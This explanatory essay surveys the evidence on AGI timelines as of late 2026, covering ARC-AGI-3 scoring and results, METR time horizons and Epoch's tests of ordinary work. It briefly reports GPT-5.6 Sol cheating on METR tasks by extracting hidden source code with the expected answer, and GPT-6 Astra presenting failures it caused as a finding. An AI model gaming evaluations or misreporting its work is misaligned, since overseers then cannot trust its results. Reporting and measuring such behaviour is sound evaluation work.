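| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni presented the result under a headline that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity, but he had asked them only when it would arrive. A respondent who expected superintelligence in 2045 and thought it would probably kill everyone would have chosen the same answer as one who expected harmless superintelligence in the year 3000. Russell himself was among the 54 who answered "more than 25 years". The answers also provide little evidence about AGI, which might come well before superintelligence.

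Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had not addressed the argument that made Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* influential. Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine might do enormous harm and that people should start working on the problem well in advance. His argument did not depend on the machine arriving soon, so a survey of arrival dates could not refute it.

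### When should preparation start?

Ng argued for waiting in 2015, when he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe when they got there. Settlers could see overpopulation building slowly and deal with it as it came, but a lack of air would be a problem on the first day. The two comparisons therefore differ on how far off the danger is and how much time people would have to act once it became obvious.

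The dispute is over how long AGI will take to arrive and how long preparing for it will take. Delaying preparation is safe only if the delay plus the preparation time is no longer than the time until AGI. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) uses this comparison to argue for starting early. Its two authors did not expect human-level AI within the next two decades, but they thought that making it safe would take several decades of research and coordination, as with climate change.

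If *T* were certainly 50 and *L* certainly 30, people could do nothing for 20 years and still be ready. The case for starting early therefore depends heavily on uncertainty. Suppose instead that AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year that begins without it, and a 50% chance of arriving within 50 years. The chance that it arrives within *t* years is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/50). If preparation takes 30 years and begins at once, there is a 34% chance that AGI arrives before it is finished. Waiting 20 years first raises that chance to 50%. These figures are only illustrative, and they overstate the chance of an early arrival if several discoveries have to come first. But they show how someone can expect AGI to be far away and still object to waiting.

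The case for waiting is reasonable. Researchers who start early may prepare for the wrong kind of machine, while those who start later have real systems to study, so *L* may shrink as AGI gets closer. If work that takes 30 years without a working system would take only five with one, much of the early effort is wasted.

In October 2025, a sceptic of progress and an AI safety researcher argued online about how soon AGI could arrive. The sceptic had put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well below 0.1%. Both doubted that language models would lead to AGI, so they argued about how fast a different approach could get there. The sceptic thought it extremely unlikely that one could go from first idea to working system in seven years. He pointed out that a key method for training neural networks dated from 1970 but had its great success in image recognition some four decades later. The researcher replied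 that language models had gone from an obscure paper in 2018 to passing doctoral exams in seven years. He added that the right idea might already be in some little-read paper, in which case much of the development time has already passed. He also noted that Wilbur Wright once guessed that human flight was 50 years away, then achieved it two years later.

The researcher rejected the rule of starting to prepare when *T* equals *L*, because nobody will know either number until it is too late and there is useful work to do now. He guessed that by the time a new approach looked impressive enough to alarm people, there might be two years left or less. The sceptic answered that he had only made a claim about *T*. He also doubted that anyone could defend a particular plan without knowing what kind of machine to plan for, and thought a bad plan might make things worse. The researcher had already done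 some early work on a specific design, publishing a critique of the safety of LeCun's proposed alternative to language models, which nobody has yet built in full.

The sceptic's doubt about planning deserves to be taken seriously, but his 0.1% estimate isn't well supported. His comparisons ranged from seven years to 73, too wide a spread to justify near-certainty in either direction, and he conceded that his view of how fast a new approach could mature was an intuition.

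### Which of the old reasons are left?

In 2016, the best reason for doubt was that AI systems were narrow, but this is mostly no longer true. A single model can now write, program and solve mathematical problems. The latest AI100 report, as summarized in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), describes AI as already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, all once thought beyond its reach. The first panel found no cause for concern about an imminent threat, but ten years later its successor concluded that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". This is far from a prediction of catastrophe, but it withdraws much of the earlier reassurance.

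The argument about goals is also somewhat weaker now. Etzioni was right that intelligence and autonomy are different, but companies have since combined them by building agents that pursue a task for days. People still choose the tasks and run the computers, so the machines with self-sustaining goals that the 2016 panel had in mind exist only partly, if at all.

Other reasons for doubt have held up better. The old promises about AI did fail, so researchers who remember them have grounds to distrust anyone who predicts a year for AGI. Some recent forecasts, however, underestimated progress. The 2026 Stanford AI100 panel says few people predicted five years earlier where AI would be now. The commercial evidence is also mixed. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel found that AI "is not yet paying its way", with no visible effect on economic statistics or company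 returns. Researchers still have no accepted theory of general intelligence, although language models got this far without one.

In 2016 Russell could agree that nothing was imminent without weakening his case, because he needed only to claim that preparation would take a long time. His argument has different implications if AGI will arrive sooner. Anyone who expects AGI within five years and believes that preparation takes decades must conclude that preparation is already late, while someone who shares Ng's estimate of 50 or 100 years may still have time to spare.

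## How well do current systems handle tasks they have never seen?

In 2019 François Chollet published a set of coloured puzzles to measure how efficiently a system learns. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. People took about 30 seconds to solve each one, but almost every language model failed them, and for about five years sceptics of progress could cite them as evidence. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and the far more capable GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the puzzles, has since released two harder tests. By November 2026 the best models had solved nearly all the tasks in all three tests.

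### A puzzle and a game

One of the public puzzles in the original test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of grids. The left grid has green lines on a black background. The right grid is the same, except that black cells completely surrounded by green lines have turned yellow. The solver then gets a new grid of green lines and has to produce its partner, with every cell correct. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept this format but made the rules more complicated, for example by applying several in sequence. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about five minutes on average for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

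ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with short video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes are no advantage. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the keys do, which shapes matter and how to win.

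In the game code-named tu93, for example, the player must discover by trial and error that the grid is a kind of maze, that some shapes in it are guards, and that others are moving patrols. Later levels of each game combine what players learned in earlier ones, so a player who passed the first level by luck will probably get stuck. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go", and they tried to avoid resembling existing games.

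Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games in which at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game. This is a much weaker claim than that a typical person can solve them all.

### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. For each level, let *h* be the median number of actions among people who completed it on their first attempt, and let *a* be the number the system took. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula in the official scoring program:

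level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

If the human median for a level is 20 actions, a system that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)², or 64%. A system that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops the run at roughly 100 actions to save money. With 16 actions the formula would give 156%, but the score is capped at 115%. An unfinished level scores zero. Only actions in the game count, so thinking longer before each one doesn't lower the score.

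Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A system can score at most 100% on each game, and its final result is the average over all the games.

The scoring rule also lowers people's scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games, because even a good player may be slow on one level and give up on another. That figure is a better estimate of an ordinary person's score than 100%.

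### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

At the launch in March, the best model scored 0.5%. On 1 May Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, published results for two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (Kamradt, 2026) examined 160 replays and the models' written reasoning, and identified three systematic kinds of error, including failures to generalize. The Decoder also reported these findings in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The sceptics' case looked strong at that point, because the same models could write software but did very poorly at a simple game that a member of the public could finish in about eight minutes.

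The table shows the scores that followed, all on games that ARC Prize keeps private. "Company settings" means a harness that manages the model's memory as the model's maker recommends.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Company settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
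| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra finished the games and, with OpenAI's settings, beat the median person on 96% of levels, using about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could complete the games. It now thinks that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

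The latest of these scores come from results that ARC Prize released on 4 December, which also covered its annual competition. Competitors must publish their systems and run them without internet access, on limited hardware that a small laboratory could afford, which rules out the largest commercial models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. The best competition entry on ARC-AGI-3 came from outside the largest companies and scored 72.56%, a few months after the best commercial models had scored below 1%. Another highly ranked entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), played the games with a compressed open model on a single graphics card.

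### A missing ability or an unfair test?

The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores comes from what each harness keeps from the model's earlier turns. Current models write hidden reasoning before each reply. The standard harness gives the model its earlier visible replies, including any notes in them, but discards the hidden reasoning.

In July, OpenAI staff examined Sol's games and found that it had to work out the game afresh after every action. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the hidden reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it needed about a sixth as much text. The Decoder reports that Chollet considered such settings fair if the company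 had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3, if all customers could use them, and if everyone reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results with and without such settings.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, criticizes the common comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. Constantin adds that with OpenAI's settings, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort at "none", the lowest level. That is 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort with the standard harness.

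Constantin's comparison is right, but the headline goes too far. OpenAI's settings contain no information about the games, such as what a guard is or how to get past one, so the solutions must have come from the model. A person who forgot all their reasoning after every move would also play badly, but nobody would conclude that they couldn't solve puzzles.

ARC Prize reasonably argues for keeping the standard harness, which supplies all the information a player needs and treats every company's model alike. The foundation also believes a future AGI should be able to succeed by deciding for itself what to write down. Astra was worse at this than its other score would suggest, but the weakness seems to be shrinking. Fable 5.2 reached 81.2% with only its own visible notes, and the newer Astra scored almost eight points higher than the older one. The standard score is useful for studying how well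 a model takes notes. The other score is a better guide to what these systems can do in practice, because companies sell their models with the memory switched on.

Another explanation for the low early scores is that models receive the picture as rows of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, more than planning, determines how well a system does. This may explain some failures of weaker models, but it can't be a serious obstacle for the strongest ones, which now solve nearly every game.

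Scores from harnesses built specially for these games deserve much less trust. A harness called Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and plan with it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported that existing Claude models scored 99% this way in July. But this was on the 25 public games, which are easier and which anyone can study in advance. They also used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, which shows how little public scores can mean. Its staff also found that a specially built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

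### Did practice spoil the tests?

ARC Prize believes practice on similar puzzles weakened its first two tests. The first system to do well on ARC-AGI-1, a version of OpenAI's o3 that scored 75.7% in December 2024, had already trained on the test's public puzzles. A developer can go much further by having a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, the model may have already seen a puzzle that closely resembles a new private one.

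ARC puzzles must have been common in the training data of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The ARC Prize Foundation gave the model puzzles as grids of digits, and its prompt included neither the test's name nor its colours. Gemini still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which matches the test's own colour code. This doesn't show that Gemini had seen any private puzzle, and the foundation could not tell whether Google had trained on the puzzles deliberately.

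Human ingenuity can also raise a score without making a machine much more general. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger wrote a program that has no neural network and searches for short rules using built-in pattern detectors. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. They meant it to demonstrate what explicit rules can add to neural networks, but it also shows how much a designer's knowledge of the puzzle format can contribute.

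ARC Prize designed its third test, ARC-AGI-3, with these problems in mind. It keeps 110 of the 135 games private and made them different from the public ones. To check for overlap, its designers asked whether a program less than half as long as two separate solutions could solve both of two games. If it could, the games were probably too similar. The precautions seem to have helped, because models that do well on the older puzzles can still do poorly on the games. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1% and 5.81%.

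A company could still build thousands of practice games of its own, and outsiders don't know enough about how Astra was made to rule this out. The rapid rise across three companies would fit either an improvement in general ability or a shared effort to beat a famous test. Such practice would make the result less impressive, but not meaningless. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games before, and nobody discounts their scores. If a system has practised on some games and can then beat most people at unfamiliar ones that designers made as different as they could, it has learned something that transfers, though how far is uncertain.

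Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this the key question. He accepts that Astra looks like a genuine advance. However, he expects it to do best where a computer can check the answers and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

### Which sceptical claims have failed

The results show that systems built on language models can do more than recombine answers they have already seen. They are also strong evidence that such systems can form a working model of an unfamiliar world. Astra's notes on one game record the positions and lengths of moving parts in a compact code it made up as it played, followed by an ordered list of changes to make. In a separate trial where it could run programs, it wrote a program to find routes through the maze in tu93, then added programs for the guards and the patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened.

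Marcus considers this a vindication, since he argued for years that AI would need explicit, symbolic models of the world. He may be right that it needed them, but sceptics who agree with him can no longer say that the leading systems lack such models. They can only say that nobody knows how reliable the models are outside games.

ARC Prize argued in its March report that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, depends on knowledge of the subject, so models do well only in areas their training covered thoroughly. The September results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of that view, unless the companies trained their models on many similar games.

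Astra's better run was also expensive, at $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved. Prices fall quickly, so this matters less than what the games leave out. They have fixed rules and definite endings, and a player's actions always have the same effect in the same situation. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity of the real world. They also do not test continual learning, because a system only has to remember what it has learned until the end of the game.

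AI systems are no longer helpless in unfamiliar surroundings without instructions, so that is no longer a reason to feel safe. The results are not evidence of misalignment, though, because the goal an ARC-AGI-3 player has to work out is one the designers put there for it to find.

### Invention and the next test

ARC Prize now sees invention as the remaining gap. According to Faisal, the foundation thinks leading systems can work exhaustively through an open problem once somebody has stated it formally. Its examples are OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. It thinks these proofs used the same abilities as the games: finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. It has not yet seen systems create genuinely new ideas. It is developing ARC-AGI-4 to test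 for this and hopes to release it in the first quarter of 2027.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, offers some independent support for this view. It used a test of innovation in AI research, and the early evidence pointed to "No". But the line between applying ideas and inventing them is hard to draw. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and it would be surprising if a proof needed no new ideas. ARC-AGI-4 will need a definition of invention precise enough to score, and companies can train for a task that has a precise score.

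The best models will probably do badly on ARC-AGI-4 at first. Their low scores alone will be weak evidence of how far away AGI is, because ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and current models can't. The time models take to catch up should be more informative. It took about five years for a model to do well on ARC-AGI-1, but less than six months on ARC-AGI-3.

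## How much professional work can current systems do without help?

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person minutes and has a definite goal. Professional work takes longer, and people often can't tell right away whether the result is good. By late 2026, AI had helped prove one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but no model could do the ordinary tasks of a small research organization to the standard the organization expects of its staff.

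### Timing people, then testing machines

The best-known measure of longer work comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so successes of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid human times and used an expert's figure,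 according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

- *t* is the task's length in human time.
- *p* is the model's predicted chance of success, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and an 80% chance means odds of 4.
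- α (alpha) is higher for a more capable model.
- β (beta) is how far the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task doubles in length.

At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

METR's original time horizons for GPT-5, for example, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when the model came out. These two points determine the whole curve. They are about 2.45 doublings apart, and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 between them, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by about 0.57.

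| Length of task for a person | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 84% |
| 34 minutes | 76% |
| 1 hour 9 minutes | 64% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 24% |

Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so requiring slightly higher reliability shortens the horizon a great deal. On this curve, GPT-5's 90% horizon would be about nine minutes and its 99% horizon about half a minute. This helps explain why Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents reliably completed some half-hour coding tasks, although METR had just estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at more than five hours.

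The curve summarizes the results without explaining them. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical puzzles, treats the formula as a convenience and found that a different formula ranked the models similarly. Even at a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

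The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though people also misread it as the time an AI can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster, so an eight-hour horizon represents less than a day of an experienced employee's work.

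### Up to a working week

METR first found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of 228 tasks, found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Soon afterwards, models had improved so much that too few of the tasks were hard enough to tell the strongest ones apart. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it now labels any measurement above 16 hours on that set unreliable.

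METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold each year, so one working week would become ten by late 2027 and about two working years by late 2028. The lengths of the new long tasks are estimates, though, so the current figures are quite uncertain even before they are extrapolated.

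Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted such runs.

The open-ended tasks come closer to a senior researcher's work. METR (2026) had used some broader tests in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. One was a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which is scored by time. Another was rating conceptual arguments, which can only be checked against other people's ratings. In November's update, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-authored the "normal technology" view, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models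 fell short on them.

Models also had to design new tests of AI, which METR's researchers then judged. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers considered none of the tests useful. It adds that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements could both be true if a test can clear the bar without being useful to METR. But Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgement, which contradicts the higher rating. The safest reading is that models came close to METR's standard within a year but did not produce a test its researchers wanted.

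### Is a task ten times as long ten times as hard?

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, and replaced METR's straight line relating time to difficulty with a flexible curve. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed in a nearly straight line. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's line did.

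This finding matters more for interpreting older progress than recent progress. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in early 2025, so most of that increase was within the easy stretch. Recent models are well past it. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their results give little reason to dismiss the growth since 2025. But their results weaken any extrapolation, because there could be another flat or steep stretch beyond the longest tasks.

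The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn a 40-hour horizon into 17 hours or 92. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. If so, exponential growth in the horizon does not necessarily mean exponential growth in the underlying ability.

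### The successes in mathematics

The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and a computer checked it. The hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. It limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are nearly 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

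FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, tests mathematical ability more systematically. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems with definite answers, so a program can check a model's response. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the only problem no AI had yet solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it had become too easy to show differences between the best models.

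Neither success quite amounts to professional work without help. Alpöge took part in the proof, and on FrontierMath, people had already chosen the problems and made sure each had an answer. Deciding which questions are worth asking is a large part of a mathematician's job.

### The failures in ordinary work

Epoch also tested models on its own employees' work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks from five areas that staff handle regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would, and Epoch graded the results against a list of requirements for human work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%.

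Some of the mistakes were basic. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models under test so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. Models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis.

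Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and published the results on 17 November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

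The total failure is less dramatic than it sounds, partly because Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do. Dropping tasks that models pass makes it more likely that they will fail all the rest. The all-or-nothing standard also hides progress. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would finish 60% of such tasks. A moderate improvement in quality could therefore produce a sudden rise in finished work.

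In software, work that passes a test may also fail to satisfy a colleague. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades an AI's change to a program on whether the maintainer responsible for the project's code would accept it. A maintainer may reject working code because it is hard to read or doesn't suit the rest of the project. In November Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Like any benchmark score, this depends partly on how hard the designers made the tasks.

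OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found the same gap in how the company's agents perform on work its researchers give them. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The 50% horizon on this work would therefore be less than four hours, about a tenth of the working week that METR measured for GPT-6 Astra.

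At 80% reliability the gap looks much wider. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. He derived the METR figures from scores on Epoch's index rather than from direct measurements. His critics pointed out that some real tasks may be impossible, perhaps because an employee left out a vital detail. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve for GPT-5, that alone would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to under five. Naam is probably right that METR's tasks make the models look more capable than they are, but the 50% comparison is a fairer guide to the size of the effect.

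### Why checkable work came first

The leading explanation is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning needs a huge number of attempts and a quick, reliable check of each. A program can check code or a formal proof, often within seconds, but nobody can judge a research plan that quickly and reliably. The plan's value may take a year to become clear, and experts may disagree about it in the meantime. A model trained on their ratings may get better at pleasing them than at planning.

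Epoch AI found some support for this account. Progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It had not sped up on a fourth, which tested models without external tools, a setting that recent training had not focused on. However, there was too little earlier data on the fourth measure to rule out a speed-up.

Checking also helps after training. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 attempts, and the checker will identify it. But if the model writes 5,000 research plans and five are excellent, somebody still has to work out which five. Models are not yet reliable enough to do this. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

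FrontierMath fits the explanation closely, since a program can check every answer. The Riemann hypothesis fits less well. A computer could check a finished proof, but until one existed, training had no successful attempt to reinforce. Whatever Claude contributed must therefore have come from skills it learned on other problems. The work also required judging which half-finished ideas to pursue, and it is unclear how much of that judging Alpöge did. The proof is evidence against the strong claim that models master only what a checker has directly rewarded. It is compatible with the weaker claim that skills learned on simple checkable problems transfer easily to difficult ones, but less easily to work that no program can check.

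METR ran a better test by keeping the subject, software, the same and changing only how the work was judged. Agents did substantially worse when reviewers assessed the whole result than when a program ran automatic tests, which supports the explanation that agents do better on work a program can check. Other results are harder to explain this way. In OpenAI's study, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the running of finished models, even though a program can test much of that code. Results also differ between checkable subjects. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics but scored 164 on Epoch's software index, against 167 for Fable 5.1. The amount of background a task requires and each company's choice of training material probably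 matter as well.

Current systems' weakness at judgement is only partly reassuring. Some dangerous work is easy to check, including parts of AI research and breaking into a computer, where the attacker either gets in or doesn't. Holding on to power for years against determined opponents would depend far more on judgement. Systems with today's strengths and weaknesses could become dangerous tools for attackers well before they could run anything by themselves.

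### Is judgement catching up?

Suppose a model's horizon on messy office work is a twentieth of its horizon on METR's tasks. If both double every 3.6 months, the office work stays about 16 months behind. If the office horizon doubles only once a year while the METR horizon keeps its pace, the gap grows from twentyfold to about 500-fold in two years. Whether the gap is growing is therefore more informative than its size today.

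The evidence is thin and mixed. METR found similar exponential growth in several other subjects, though from different starting points, which suggests a delay. But it used benchmarks, which mostly have checkable answers. Naam reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. That suggests a growing gap, but the data cover only four months at one company. Between Epoch's two rounds, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% within weeks, if the rounds are comparable, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%.

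The evidence that skill is spreading would be clearer if a model repeatedly met a professional standard on open-ended work it had not practised, as rated by judges who didn't know which results came from a machine. METR could count how many AI-designed tests its researchers adopt. A laboratory could also let models and senior researchers each choose a set of projects, fund both sets, and compare the results. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The project comparison, for example, might take a year to produce a single result, and that delay also makes it hard to train models to choose projects well.

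## Which abilities do sceptics say are missing, and are they?

Sceptics can accept AI's results in mathematics and software and still doubt that present methods lead to AGI. They usually argue that current models lack certain abilities altogether, and that larger models of the same kind would lack them too. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives a typical list, drawn up by a panel of researchers in 2025. According to the panel, AI systems plan poorly over long periods, cannot learn continuously, have no structured memory of past events, and are weak at causal reasoning and at dealing with the physical world. Other sceptics add that the systems need far too much data and fail on anything unfamiliar.

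### Learning on the job

A new employee is usually much more useful after six months, mostly because of what they have learned at work. A language model doesn't improve this way, because its weights stay fixed after release. A chatbot that remembers a user's name is reading it from a stored file. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such a system to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and so tattoos clues on himself.

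Developers could keep training a model while it is in use, but a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights. Training on new material adjusts those weights to reduce the error on that material, and nothing in the basic calculation protects older skills. Researchers have known since 1989 that this can erase earlier learning, and they call it catastrophic forgetting.

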